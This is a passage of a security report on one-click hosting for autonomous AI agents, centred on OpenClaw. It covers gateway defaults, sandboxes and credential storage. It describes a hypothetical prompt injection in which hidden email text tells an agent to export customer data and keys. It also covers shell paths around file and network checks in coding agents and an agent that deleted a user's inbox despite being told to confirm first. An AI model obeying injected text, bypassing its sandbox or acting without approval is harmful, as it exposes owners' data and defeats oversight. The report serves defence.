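# Security risks of one-click hosting for autonomous AI agents

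## What one-click agent hosting is

One-click agent hosting is a cloud service that deploys an autonomous AI agent with one command or click. An agent here means software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell (a command line that runs programs), a mailbox or a database. Anyone who sets up an agent by hand has to decide what it may access, where its passwords are stored and who can send it commands. In a one-click deployment, the provider chooses every setting that the customer does not. DigitalOcean, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and OpenAI all offer some form of one-click hosting.

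Those settings affect what an attacker can do. This matters more for agents than for most hosted software, because an agent acts on text that strangers can write.

### What an agent consists of

An agent has five main parts. The model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, reads text and produces the next step. The tools are the programs that carry out that step. The memory holds notes and past conversations that the agent keeps from one session to the next. The gateway is the always-running process through which messages and commands reach the agent. The credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let whoever holds them act on a service. An agent with a mailbox, a chat channel and a database needs a credential for each, plus one for the model.

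These parts work in a loop. A message comes in through the gateway, and the software adds relevant memory and passes everything to the model. The model responds with an action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command with whatever permissions it has and returns the result to the model, which picks another action, until the task ends.

An agent's model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as text in the same stream, which leaves it open to prompt injection. An attacker places text in a message, page or file, and the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) explains why this does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. Hostile text can spoil a chatbot's answer, but in an agent it can redirect a running process that holds real privileges, and that process can then fetch secrets or send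 data out. The paper traces the danger to the combination of untrusted input, autonomous action, add-on extensions and privileged access, each of which engineers could manage on its own. It argues from architecture and reports no experiment, so it explains how the harm can grow but doesn't show how often it does.

Products also differ in how much they let an agent do unsupervised. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, from the security company Trend Micro, compares OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. ChatGPT Agent typically asks for confirmation before it sends an email and refuses bank transfers altogether. OpenClaw doesn't enforce such approval, and it keeps a persistent memory whose contents an attacker could steal. Trend Micro sells products meant to address these risks, but its conclusion is fairly restrained. It says that OpenClaw amplifies dangers all agents share,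 and that even flawless configuration would make an attack harder but not impossible.

If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text, the deployer's main defense is to limit the damage when it doesn't. The reach of a compromise is everything an attacker can read, change or use after taking over one agent. The rule of least privilege, which gives each identity only the permissions its task needs, is meant to keep that reach small.

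### OpenClaw, from release to version 2.0

Much of the evidence on fast agent deployment concerns OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published as Warelay on 24 November 2025. It is free software that runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and works with an outside model the user chooses. It was called Clawdbot by early January 2026, became Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark complaints, and became OpenClaw three days later. The older names still appear in links and error messages, which can confuse readers of the documentation.

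Adoption was quick. By early March the project had about 250,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, according to InfoQ (2026). Stars measure attention rather than installations, but hosting companies responded to that attention. On 30 January, the day of the last renaming, DigitalOcean engineer Freddie Rice described his company's one-click version and named speed as the first priority and security as the second. In mid-February the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the founder of ai.com, who promised a secure OpenClaw that needed no technical skills, but Willison found that visitors could so far only reserve a name. AWS launched its version on 4 March. That month the Chinese government restricted the software at state agencies and state-owned companies.

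Steinberger had announced on 14 February that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026, with 933 contributors and more than 16,000 proposed code changes by the OpenClaw team's count. The team cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup so that new users could get to a first conversation sooner. It also added shared cloud sessions, in which several people work with one agent. Reviewers doubted that security had improved as much as ease of use.

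### Four forms of fast deployment

A prebuilt server image is a copy of a configured server that a customer can start in a cloud account. DigitalOcean's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a current example. One click creates a virtual server with OpenClaw installed, generates a random access token for the gateway, limits the rate of incoming traffic and runs the agent under a user account without administrator rights. The setup also runs the agent's work in containers and turns on pairing, which requires the owner to approve each device or chat account before it can communicate with the agent.

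The customer controls this machine completely once it runs, and supplies the keys for the model and the messaging channels. The operating system patches itself, as Rice explains, but OpenClaw stays at the installed release until the owner runs an update script. *Get started with OpenClaw on Lightsail*, AWS's guide to a similar image on its simplified server service, also leaves OpenClaw updates to the owner, and adds that the "Update" button in the dashboard will not work because it lacks administrator rights. This matters because OpenClaw changes so fast. Before 2.0, its team had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. DigitalOcean's *OpenClaw* marketplace listing gives the image version as 2026.7.1-2 and the OpenClaw package inside it as 2026.5.6. One of the numbers may be out of date, but a customer cannot tell from the listing which release will start.

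A managed agent runtime is a cloud service that runs a customer's agent code on the provider's servers. One example is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, which AWS advertises as turning a local agent into a cloud service with a few lines of code. Each user session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that AWS destroys when the session ends. This provides tenant isolation, the separation between customers who share a provider's machines. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, AWS secures the machines and patches the operating system kernel, while the customer is responsible for the agent's code and libraries, for permissions, and for preventing prompt injection. A customer who supplies a complete container must also rebuild it when its contents need patches. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* describes a newer variant in which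 agents run on machines in the customer's own account, with a different division of responsibilities.

The agent on such a runtime acts under an execution role, a cloud identity that determines what it may read, change or call. The customer owns this role but may not have designed it. In AWS's starter toolkit, one configuration command creates a role if the customer doesn't name one, according to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*. AWS now recommends a newer command-line tool for new projects, but warns that the policies this tool generates grant broad access and are not suitable for production.

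An agent builder is a visual tool for assembling and publishing agents without writing much code. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio an employee, whom Microsoft calls a maker, assembles an agent in a web page and publishes it to colleagues. Microsoft runs and updates the machines. The security company Pluto Security describes the customer's side as everything the maker configures: topics, knowledge sources and connections to other systems. Identity depends on one setting. By default the agent's connections use the credentials of whoever is talking to it, according to Microsoft, but a maker can have it use the maker's own credentials for everybody. A junior employee could then read through the agent what only the maker may open. Microsoft (2026) includes this arrangement in a list of common misconfigurations, as a route to privilege escalation. (OpenAI's competing Agent Builder is a poor example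 by now, since OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) carries a later notice that the product ends on 30 November 2026.)

Some services host the agent entirely. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that a team builds once, shares in ChatGPT or Slack, and leaves running in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI controls the machine and its software, including updates. The customer's organisation controls the agents' permissions and little else.

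### The decisions behind a deployment

A careful person who deploys an agent by hand has nine decisions to make. The table lists each decision and what happens by default in one-click products.

| Decision | What a careful deployer settles | What one click does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which account the agent acts under, separate from any person's | AWS's starter toolkit creates an execution role |
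| Permissions | Which records and actions that account covers | The toolkit's role can read every container image repository in the account's region and call any foundation model on AWS's model service |
| Credential storage | Where keys lie, and whether the agent's own programs can read them | AWS's OpenClaw image keeps channel credentials in a folder on the server |
| Network access | Who can reach the agent, and what it can reach | Both OpenClaw images serve the dashboard at the server's public address, behind a token and pairing |
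| Sandbox | Which files, network and programs the agent can use | Containers on the OpenClaw images; a microVM per session on AgentCore |
| Logging | Which actions leave a record, and where | DigitalOcean's image logs web requests to the server |
| Updates | Who patches what, and how soon | The system under DigitalOcean's image patches itself; OpenClaw waits for the owner |
| Review | Who else checks the configuration before launch | Copilot Studio scans the agent and warns its maker, according to Microsoft; the OpenClaw image guides include no review step |
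| Off switch | How to stop the agent and cancel its credentials | On AWS's image the owner logs in to stop the gateway, then revokes each channel credential at its source |

In DigitalOcean's setup, the customer chooses a model provider, pastes a key and pairs a browser. DigitalOcean applies the other settings without asking, and several are stricter than a hurried person would choose. AWS's *Amazon Lightsail now offers OpenClaw, a private self-hosted AI assistant* (2026) lists sandboxing, encrypted access, device pairing and automatic snapshots as built in, but AWS's own guide includes a step for the customer to enable snapshots.

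A provider's default network settings can conflict with its own advice. AWS's *Introducing OpenClaw on Amazon Lightsail to run your autonomous private AI agents* tells customers that they can start chatting with "no additional configuration required", and also recommends never exposing the gateway to the open internet. Yet the setup guide has the owner open the dashboard in a browser at the server's public address. An exposed instance is an installation whose interface answers requests from the public internet, whether or not it asks for a login. By that definition, an image set up exactly as the guide describes appears to be exposed from its first day, although a stranger would still have to get past the token and the pairing.

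Customers soon find the default sandbox too restrictive. DigitalOcean reports that the most common issue after a fresh installation is an agent that can only chat, because the sandbox blocks shell commands and outgoing traffic. Its remedy is three commands that route execution through the gateway, turn off the prompts that ask a person for approval, and raise the agent's execution level to "full". DigitalOcean says this loosens restrictions inside the sandbox but leaves the sandbox in place. AWS documents the same three commands but says that tools then run directly on the host instead of in an isolated container, with significantly less separation from the rest of the system. The two images may differ, or DigitalOcean may be counting the agent's restricted user account as a sandbox, though such an account is a much weaker barrier than a container. In either case, the default settings are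 a poor guide to how an agent that does useful work is configured.

Customers tend not to notice that an agent has no off switch until they need one. Willison (2026) reproduced a post by an OpenClaw user who had told her agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. No attacker was involved. Forgotten agents are a less visible form of the problem, and Microsoft's list of misconfigurations includes published agents that have been dormant for 30 days but still have their access.

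### One support agent, deployed twice

A hypothetical online bicycle parts shop wants an agent to answer support email. The agent needs access to the support mailbox and customer database, and a shell for running small scripts that unpack attachments.

An engineer first deploys it by hand, which takes her several days. She creates a mail account that can read the support inbox and save drafts but cannot send. The agent's only access to the database is a lookup she writes, which returns the orders belonging to the sender's address. The shell runs in a container that holds the current attachment and has no network connection or keys. A separate program holds the credentials and adds them to approved requests, so the agent never sees them. The logs go to another machine, and the memory is cleared after every conversation. A colleague checks the setup, and disabling one account stops everything.

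Now the shop's owner sets up the agent instead, from a prebuilt server image. He presses the button, pastes a model key and pairs his browser. He connects his own mailbox because he already has its password. He also gives the agent the shop website's database login, which can read and change every table. The agent can't run scripts at first, so he looks up the problem, enters the three commands and has it working before lunch.

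A week later, an email arrives that looks like a complaint about a late parcel. It also contains an instruction, written in white on a white background below the signature, to export the customer table, gather any files with keys in them and send everything to an outside address. The attacker needed no password, since anyone may write to a support mailbox. The gateway token and the pairing do not help, because they control who may command the agent, and this email is material the agent has to read to do its job.

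Suppose the model follows the instruction in both deployments. In the engineer's version, the compromise affects only one draft and perhaps one customer's order history. The lookup returns the sender's own orders, or one other customer's if the attacker forged the sender's address. An employee reads the draft before anything is sent. The shell contains no keys and has no outbound network access.

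In the owner's version, the agent reads the whole customer table and sends it to the attacker without an approval prompt. It can also change or delete the records. If the agent's user account can read the keys on the server, the agent can send those too. The attacker can then use the mailbox to get into services that nobody connected to the agent. For example, he requests a password reset at the shop's payment provider and sends a second email instructing the agent to forward the reset link. An instruction saved in the agent's memory can also take effect again in later sessions. When the owner notices, he has to stop the agent and then cancel every credential separately. Any credential the attacker copied keeps working until the owner cancels it.

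A managed agent runtime would change only part of this. The microVM would keep the attacker away from AWS's other customers and would disappear after the session. But the attacker could still use the website's database login to access the same tables. AWS also warns that any code inside the microVM can obtain the execution role's credentials, so the attacker could do whatever that role permits. The shop's losses would therefore depend on the permissions it had granted.

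The example is somewhat unfair to one-click hosting, because the owner chose the database login and entered the three commands. The provider is partly responsible, since its setup never prompted him for narrower access and its help page recommended those commands. If he had installed OpenClaw by hand in the same hurry, he would probably have pasted the same login, and he might also have skipped the encryption and the pairing.

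Several kinds of evidence help show how many real deployments resemble the owner's. Researchers read the default settings in agent software and templates, attack hosting platforms to find weaknesses, and scan the internet for agents that respond to outside connections. Incident reports document actual harm, but only harm that someone noticed and disclosed. Surveys record what organisations say they do, and official guidance sets out what authorities think they should do.

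## Default settings in agent software and templates

Researchers can learn agent software's defaults without attacking it, because much of its code, sample configurations and setup guides are public. But they can still misread them. In early 2026, two security companies published opposite accounts of OpenClaw's most basic default, which determines who can connect to an agent's gateway.

### Where OpenClaw's gateway listens

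A program that listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. Listening on 0.0.0.0 lets it accept connections on every address the machine has, which on a rented server usually includes a public one. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, SecurityScorecard reported that OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0 by default and argued that it should use loopback. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* instead describes OpenClaw as listening locally, and says its documentation tells remote users to connect through an encrypted tunnel.

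The documentation supports Censys on ordinary installations. In early February, a Chinese blog post on the gateway's network modes, *openclaw gateway的网络绑定模式*, reproduced a sample configuration with the loopback setting. A March tutorial from Datawhale, a Chinese open-source learning community, gave the same default and added that the gateway will not start on a non-loopback address unless the owner has configured a login. The *Network exposure* page of OpenClaw's current documentation still gives loopback as the default on regular hosts.

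The default is different in containers and seems to have changed during 2026. Each container has its own loopback address, so a gateway that listens there cannot be reached even from a browser on the host machine. OpenClaw's configuration reference gives loopback as the default in Docker, a widely used container system, but according to the network page, a gateway that detects a container and has no configured address listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning all network interfaces. Containers apparently had a separate default by May, when OpenClaw announced that test version 2026.5.10-beta.5 would treat Fly Machines, the virtual machines of the hosting company Fly.io, as containers. Owners there who had left the setting blank could have switched their gateway from loopback to all interfaces just by updating.

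SecurityScorecard's statement is therefore wrong about OpenClaw in general, though it fits some container installations. Techzine doesn't specify which version or installation method the statement refers to. SecurityScorecard may have examined a container, or it may have mistakenly inferred the default from its scan, which would find only gateways that respond.

### How an installer makes a local gateway public

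OpenClaw's Docker setup script changes the gateway from its local default to "lan", the project's name for 0.0.0.0. OpenClaw explains that this lets a browser on the owner's machine reach the gateway inside the container. The manual instructions shipped with version 2026.5.7 set the same value.

This setting is meant for local access, but it can also let in outside connections. Docker forwards a port from the machine to the container and, unless the installer specifies an address, accepts connections to that port on every address the machine has. A home router usually blocks outside connections to a laptop with this setup, but on a rented server with a public address, anyone can reach the login page. A firewall may not help, because forwarded traffic bypasses the ordinary rules for incoming connections. OpenClaw tells owners to add firewall rules to a separate Docker list and then scan their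 public address to check which ports are open.

An installer can avoid this exposure by publishing the port only at the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. The third-party installation script *OpenClaw Deploy*, from ops-library, does this by default. If the owner adds a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and passes them on, the script sets the gateway inside the container to "lan" but keeps the host machine's port on loopback. A configuration file that contains "lan" therefore does not prove that the gateway is directly open to the internet.

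The prebuilt server images from DigitalOcean and AWS deliberately make the dashboard public, protected by a token and pairing. The sample code in the OpenClaw quick start from E2B, a company that rents cloud sandboxes, starts the gateway on "lan" with a token but turns off the device check, using a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". If the customer hasn't supplied a token, the code uses "my-gateway-token". The example sandbox expires after an hour, and E2B recommends turning off the insecure settings after testing. OpenClaw has since changed the device-check setting so that it has no effect.

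A proxy can also expose a gateway that still listens on loopback. The proxy often runs on the same machine, so a stranger's request reaches the gateway from the loopback address and looks local. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) documents a case in OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, which links the agent to Apple's iMessage. The code accepted any loopback request as authenticated, so an outsider could submit messages through a proxy without the configured password. Current versions reject requests forwarded by a proxy the owner hasn't listed as trusted, except on certain routes that do their own checks.

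### Logins, permissions and the sandbox

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the project's defaults as conservative, which is mostly fair for access to the agent. The gateway requires a login by default, and the setup process generates a token even for local use. On most chat channels, an unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message. OpenClaw lists the wide network setting in containers as a deliberate exception.

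Some of this strictness was added gradually. Test version 2026.3.31-beta.1 stopped OpenClaw from accepting some direct local requests without the configured token. It also began blocking the installation of add-ons when a scan found dangerous code. Before version 2026.2.2, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), the gateway skipped its device check for any connection that presented a token, without first checking that the token was valid. This flaw was not visible in the settings, so an owner could have required pairing without getting its protection.

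The defaults restrict much less what the agent may do once it has an instruction. OpenClaw runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which the project defends as intentional for a setup with one trusted operator. The sandbox is optional, and turning it on is the first item in a security checklist for users from Auth0, which sells login services. OpenClaw's audit command checks for configurations that contain sandbox settings while the sandbox itself is off, which suggests that some users believe they have turned it on when they haven't.

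These defaults would not have stopped the bicycle shop's attacker, who never had to contact the gateway. DigitalOcean's container setup restricts the agent more than OpenClaw's own defaults do.

### What users' configurations contain

To examine how people configure OpenClaw, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, collected every publicly indexed copy of its main configuration file on GitHub on 27 April 2026, finding 104 files in 88 repositories. They classified 49 as templates, 36 as backups of configurations that users had run, 14 as active deployments and 5 as files in other formats. After removing duplicates and parsing the rest, they had 82 usable files. They checked each one for limits on the commands an agent may run, a sandbox and a gateway login.

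| Type of file | Files | Command limits | Sandbox | Gateway login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 (80.6%) |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 (14.3%) |
| Community Docker templates | 7 | 1 (14.3%) | 0 | 6 (85.7%) |
| All usable files | 82 | 3 (3.7%) | 0 | 51 (62.2%) |

The survey's sample is too small to show that nobody turns these controls on, but it supports the claim that few people do. Zhang and colleagues calculate that zero out of 36 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9.7%, and the same calculation for the 14 active deployments gives about 23%.

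Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators protect the wrong boundary, because 29 backups combine a login with no command limits and no sandbox. This pattern may have a simpler explanation in OpenClaw's defaults. If setup worked in early 2026 as it does now, a user who changed nothing would have ended up with a token, no command limits and no sandbox, so those 29 users may never have made a decision about security. The low login figure for active deployments is also hard to interpret, because a file without a login setting doesn't necessarily belong to an open gateway. The gateway requires a login by default, and owners can supply the password outside the file.

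The paper gives `tools.sandbox` as the setting checked for its sandbox figure, but OpenClaw's current documentation lists the sandbox's container settings under `agents.defaults.sandbox`. If the search covered only `tools.sandbox`, it could have missed users who had turned the sandbox on.

Publicly shared configuration files are also an unrepresentative sample of running systems, because people who publish them may be unusually careless or unusually expert, and may edit them first, for instance to remove credentials. The files don't show protection from outside OpenClaw, such as a separate computer or a dedicated virtual machine. The survey also didn't check whether the people who wrote the files had been attacked, so a permissive setting is an opportunity for an attacker but not evidence of a breach.

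Zhang and colleagues also downloaded 393 templates from the two largest community collections. These are SOUL.md files, plain-text descriptions of an agent's personality and rules that OpenClaw adds to the model's instructions. Of these templates, 216 (55%) had no security directive. The other 177 had some security language, typically a rule such as never writing keys to a log. The paper gives inconsistent counts of templates with the strongest kind of directive, which forbids an agent to change its own configuration at a stranger's request. One passage gives the count as zero, and another gives it as fewer than five.

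### Whether the controls work

A directive in a template does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Zhang and colleagues tested such directives on OpenClaw with four models, using their own attack, which uses hostile content to make lasting changes to an agent's instructions. The attack succeeded in 65% of runs with no defense. General advice to be careful reduced that to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data, never as instructions, reduced it to 53%. The attack still succeeded in 37% of runs when the directive explicitly banned changes to the configuration files.

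The built-in controls did better because they don't depend on the model's judgment. With command limits on, none of the attack's commands ran. The attack still changed the agent's instructions in 75% of runs, compared with 79% without the limits, because OpenClaw writes files through a tool that the command limits don't cover. With the sandbox on, no change survived in any run, because changes stay in a temporary container that disappears when the session ends. This result would therefore not vary much with the model.

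The result applies to attacks that need to alter files on the host. A sandbox would not have protected the bicycle shop's customer table, because the agent held the database login. Sandboxes can also have vulnerabilities. Techzine lists one in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-24763, that let an attacker escape the Docker sandbox until the project fixed it in late January.

Few people use the sandbox, even though it works well. Zhang and colleagues argue that security settings get in users' way until they give up. Their evidence is 14 GitHub reports of problems with the approval system, filed between February and April 2026. One user found that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day and went back to an older version. Another permanently approved the harmless command `whoami` and discovered that OpenClaw had approved the whole shell, which made later prompts pointless. A third, who was probably trying to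 remove a restriction, complained that "full", OpenClaw's most permissive setting, had no effect.

These reports show that the approval system annoyed people and sometimes failed, but only the first clearly describes someone abandoning it. They also concern approvals, not the sandbox. DigitalOcean provides better evidence for the argument, since it tells customers on its help page how to loosen a sandbox that gets in their way.

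### Defaults in other agents

Other agents besides OpenClaw also have loose internal controls. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied five of them in *Ring-0 by Default*: the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google, and the open platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which an operating system's core runs without restrictions. They argue that an agent now does much of an operating system's work, managing files, programs and network connections, but has few of its internal protections. Whatever the model outputs runs with the permissions of the user who started the agent, even if text on a web page prompted it.

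The researchers listed 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks, such as access checks, memory limits and tamper-proof logs, and searched product documentation, source code and published research for each one's counterpart in agents. They found no counterpart for 65, which they classed as missing, and judged that only 11 worked essentially as they do in an operating system. They classed another 26 as degraded because the function exists but its protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that can be bypassed by another route. The classifications of 84 of the 116 mechanisms rest on the researchers' own analysis of documents and design.

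In the study's table of the five systems, Li, Huang and colleagues credited a system with a capability even if it is off by default. All five get credit for a sandbox around the whole agent, but a customer can't tell from the table whether a new installation runs inside one.

Their thirteen experiments on the three coding agents are better evidence. The researchers used a fresh container for each run and separately tested the default permission mode, an intermediate mode, and a bypass mode that removes most checks. For many runs they replaced the model with a script that attempted a forbidden action, which showed what the software blocks regardless of how a model behaves.

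The three products protected files in different ways. By default, Codex CLI ran in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, while Claude Code asked for approval. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in bypass mode. But in bypass mode, a shell command could write to the same place under all three products. When the researchers let a real model choose its own actions, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

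Network checks had the same gap. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check an address before contacting it, but a shell command reached an internal address in all three products. Helper agents also get the permissions of the agent that starts them. In all 45 runs, a helper could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. A customer who loosens a setting for one task may therefore loosen it for every helper too.

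The researchers tested specific versions of the three products with one model, and ran them without their interactive screens. They measured whether a barrier holds, not how often attacks succeed. Their results don't rank the products, and some may be out of date after the next release. They do show that a buyer can't judge a protection just by seeing it in a settings menu, since the same limit may apply to one tool and not to another.

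### Copied templates and the case for loose defaults

A weak default does more damage when many people start from the same copy. People who configure agents by hand make different mistakes, and an attacker has to find each one. If a thousand customers start from one template, an attack that works on one will probably work on most of the others. E2B's sample token is an extreme case, because everyone who ran the code without choosing a token got the same one, which was printed in public documentation. Fixing a template protects new customers but doesn't change the copies already running.

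Copying also spreads good defaults. If a provider turns the sandbox on in its image, every customer starts with it, including those who would never have looked for the setting. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, classified more than 50 OpenClaw derivatives and found that developers' changes clustered in security, in how the agent runs and in where it runs. They also argue that the features that opened OpenClaw to non-technical users, such as its chat interface, its access to the whole system and its open marketplace for add-ons, created its most serious vulnerabilities. Their classification depends on categories they defined, and changing a derivative's security design doesn't necessarily make it safer.

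Defenders of loose defaults reply that these settings are meant for development and make sense there. A programmer who tries an agent on a spare machine, with no real data and a test key, loses little if something goes wrong. Constant approval prompts would slow her down and teach her to click "yes" without reading. OpenClaw's permissive setting is for one trusted operator who controls the machine, and E2B labels its insecure settings as insecure. These defenders blame whoever moves a test setup into live service without changing it.

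The reply is persuasive for software that people install to experiment with. It is weaker for one-click hosting, where the customer may never go through a test stage and the provider knows that the agent will run on a rented server. Some defaults also stop working when an agent moves to a server. Claude Code's approval prompt protects a developer at the keyboard, but nobody is there to answer it when an agent runs overnight on a server. Unless the provider has supplied a sandbox or narrower permissions, the owner has to choose between an agent that stops at every prompt and one that runs without prompts.

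## How deployed agents store credentials

An agent that works overnight has to log in to its services while nobody is there to type a password, so its keys must be somewhere the software can read them. On many installations the agent's shell commands can read them too, so whoever takes over the agent can also take the keys.

### The path of one key

The owner of the bicycle shop gave his agent the website's database login. A login like this is often a connection string, a single line that contains the database's address, a user name and a password.

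The credential usually enters through a setup form. With a prebuilt server image, the form runs on the owner's server, while a hosted service's form sends the credential to the provider. Some owners will instead paste the credential into the chat when the agent asks for it, which sends it straight to the company that runs the model and leaves a copy in the conversation history. OpenClaw tells owners in *Secrets management* never to answer an agent's ordinary question with a credential, and offers a masked input for entering credentials.

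By default, OpenClaw saves credentials as readable text in its main configuration file, a file of login profiles, a file of environment settings called `.env` or the model files it generates. OpenClaw warns that the agent can read any of these files if its tools can open the folder. Other programs running under the same user account, the machine's administrator and anyone who gets hold of a backup can also read them. Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, adds that other users of the same machine can read them if the folder's permissions are loose. Huang's analysis describes what the code would allow and reports no actual attack.

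When the gateway starts, it loads the credential string into memory, where add-ons may be able to read it. Auth0 considers this the real weakness. All add-ons have the same access, so a compromised calendar add-on could steal a GitHub token even if the file is encrypted.

The agent typically queries the database through a tool server, a small program that presents an outside service to the model as a set of tools. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The gateway launches the tool server as a child process and passes it the string in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Child processes normally inherit all their parent's variables, so a shell command may receive keys it does not need.

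A sandbox doesn't necessarily protect an agent's credentials. Nous Research, which develops the open-source agent Hermes, explains in *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* that the Docker sandbox where Hermes runs commands normally contains the real keys for model providers. The sandbox protects the host's other files, but a hijacked agent can print the keys with one command and send them out.

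The string doesn't need to appear in logs or in the model's context (the text it receives at each step), because the model only requests a query and the tool server adds the login. But if the connection fails and the agent opens the configuration file to find out why, the command returns the file's contents, and OpenClaw saves them with the rest of the conversation. According to Huang, these histories stay on disk until someone sets a rule to delete them. OpenClaw redacts sensitive values from its logs by default, but a filter that looks for known key formats could miss a password that the owner made up.

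The command's result also goes to the model provider. After that, an attacker without access to the machine may be able to get the result from the agent by sending a message that persuades it to repeat what it has read.

### Keys on a hosted platform

When a provider hosts the whole agent, it also stores the key. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* gives the example of Microsoft Security Copilot. Customers give Microsoft passwords or keys for other companies' security products, and Microsoft keeps them on its own servers. Storing the key with the provider removes it from the customer's laptop but puts many customers' keys in one place. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* mentions a flaw at the tool-server host Smithery that exposed the keys of thousands of customers.

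A provider also decides which of a customer's agents can use a key. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) examined this on Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for running Python agents. In the first quarter of 2026, they audited its 204 documented endpoints, the addresses where software can send the platform requests. They found that all agents in an account shared the account's secrets. If the bicycle shop ran a second agent there to post its opening hours on social media, an attacker who hijacked that agent could also get the database login.

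Agentverse also kept no permanent record of what agents did. Customers could fetch recent log entries but couldn't search them. Dey and Viradecha rate the shared secrets as a high-severity gap and the missing record as a medium-severity one. The two gaps make each other worse because an owner who discovers a theft late may not be able to tell which agent leaked the secret.

These findings date from early 2026, and Agentverse may have changed since. A newer version of its API already had an endpoint for secrets, but it rejected the researchers' requests, so the audit did not establish whether that version can assign a secret to a single agent. Dey and Viradecha describe the platform's design but do not report trying to steal one agent's secret through another.

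### Four ways to hold a key

The table compares four arrangements by what an attacker gains from hijacking the agent.

| Arrangement | What the attacker can copy | What the hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext file or environment variable | The key, which works from any machine that can reach the service | Anything the key permits |
| Encrypted store that hands the key to the agent | The key, once a program has loaded it | Anything the key permits |
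| Proxy that adds the key outside the sandbox | A placeholder that is useless elsewhere | Any request that the proxy lets through |
| Short-lived token limited to one task | A token that soon expires | Anything the task permits, until the token expires |

An encrypted store protects a key only until a program needs it. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) presents a free tool from the security company Astrix. The tool fetches a key from AWS Secrets Manager, a cloud vault, and starts the tool server with the key in an environment variable. Astrix claims this leaves no exposed secrets on the machine. That may be true of the machine's files, but programs under the same user account can usually read each other's environment variables. Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't limit what a key permits or make the key expire sooner.

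The store also needs its own login. Under OpenClaw's instructions for the password manager Bitwarden, the gateway has an access token for the store. If the agent's shell inherits that token, a hijacked agent could request every key the token covers, including keys it had never used. According to OpenClaw, its references to outside stores "are not a process-isolation boundary". Owners must also enable these references for each credential, and older copies of credentials in backups and generated files remain readable.

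A credential store prevents the common accident of publishing a key along with the configuration file, provided the file contains only a reference to the key.

A proxy goes further by keeping the key out of the agent's environment. In Hermes's version, the sandbox holds a meaningless token in place of each key, and all outgoing traffic passes through a program on the host. That program decrypts each request, swaps the token for the real key and sends the request on. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes a similar proxy, which is off by default and releases each key only to the destination it belongs to. OpenClaw cautions that neither project's proxy replaces isolating processes and networks.

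But a hijacked agent can misuse a key it never sees. DataRobot, a vendor that argues for this arrangement in *Credentials should never reach the model*, concedes that prompt injection can still make an agent attempt a call it shouldn't. Whether the call succeeds depends on the proxy's rules. If the shop used a proxy that attached the database login to any query, the attacker's email could still make the agent export the customer table. The engineer's narrow lookup would prevent this. A proxy designed for web requests probably couldn't handle the shop's database login, since databases such as PostgreSQL use their own protocols.

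Short-lived tokens make a stolen credential less useful to a thief. Under OAuth, a standard for delegating access, the owner approves a program once, and the service issues it tokens that expire and grant only certain permissions. MCP added OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that some services don't support it, so many tools still ask for long-term keys.

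OAuth doesn't always eliminate the long-term secret either. An agent that runs for months can't ask its owner for approval every hour, so the service often gives it a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that it exchanges for new access tokens. The agent has to store the refresh token, and OpenClaw's references to outside secret stores don't cover it. Execution roles on cloud runtimes also use temporary credentials, but a role may permit far more than one task.

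*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a stricter design, in which a separate program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs its requests. The owner signs a mandate that lists the services and actions the agent may use, and approves high-risk actions one at a time on a phone or other device. In the cloud, each key lasts for a single task. Ganesan hasn't built a full version and supports the design with an informal argument. Even if that argument is right, a hijacked agent can misuse whatever the mandate permits. A mandate to look up one customer's orders would have limited the shop's loss to those orders, but a mandate to read the orders table would have exposed every customer's orders.

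### Four failure classes, applied to the shop's login

Ganesan bases the design on four classes of failure, drawn from five incidents in 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials. The bicycle shop's connection string is an example of all four classes.

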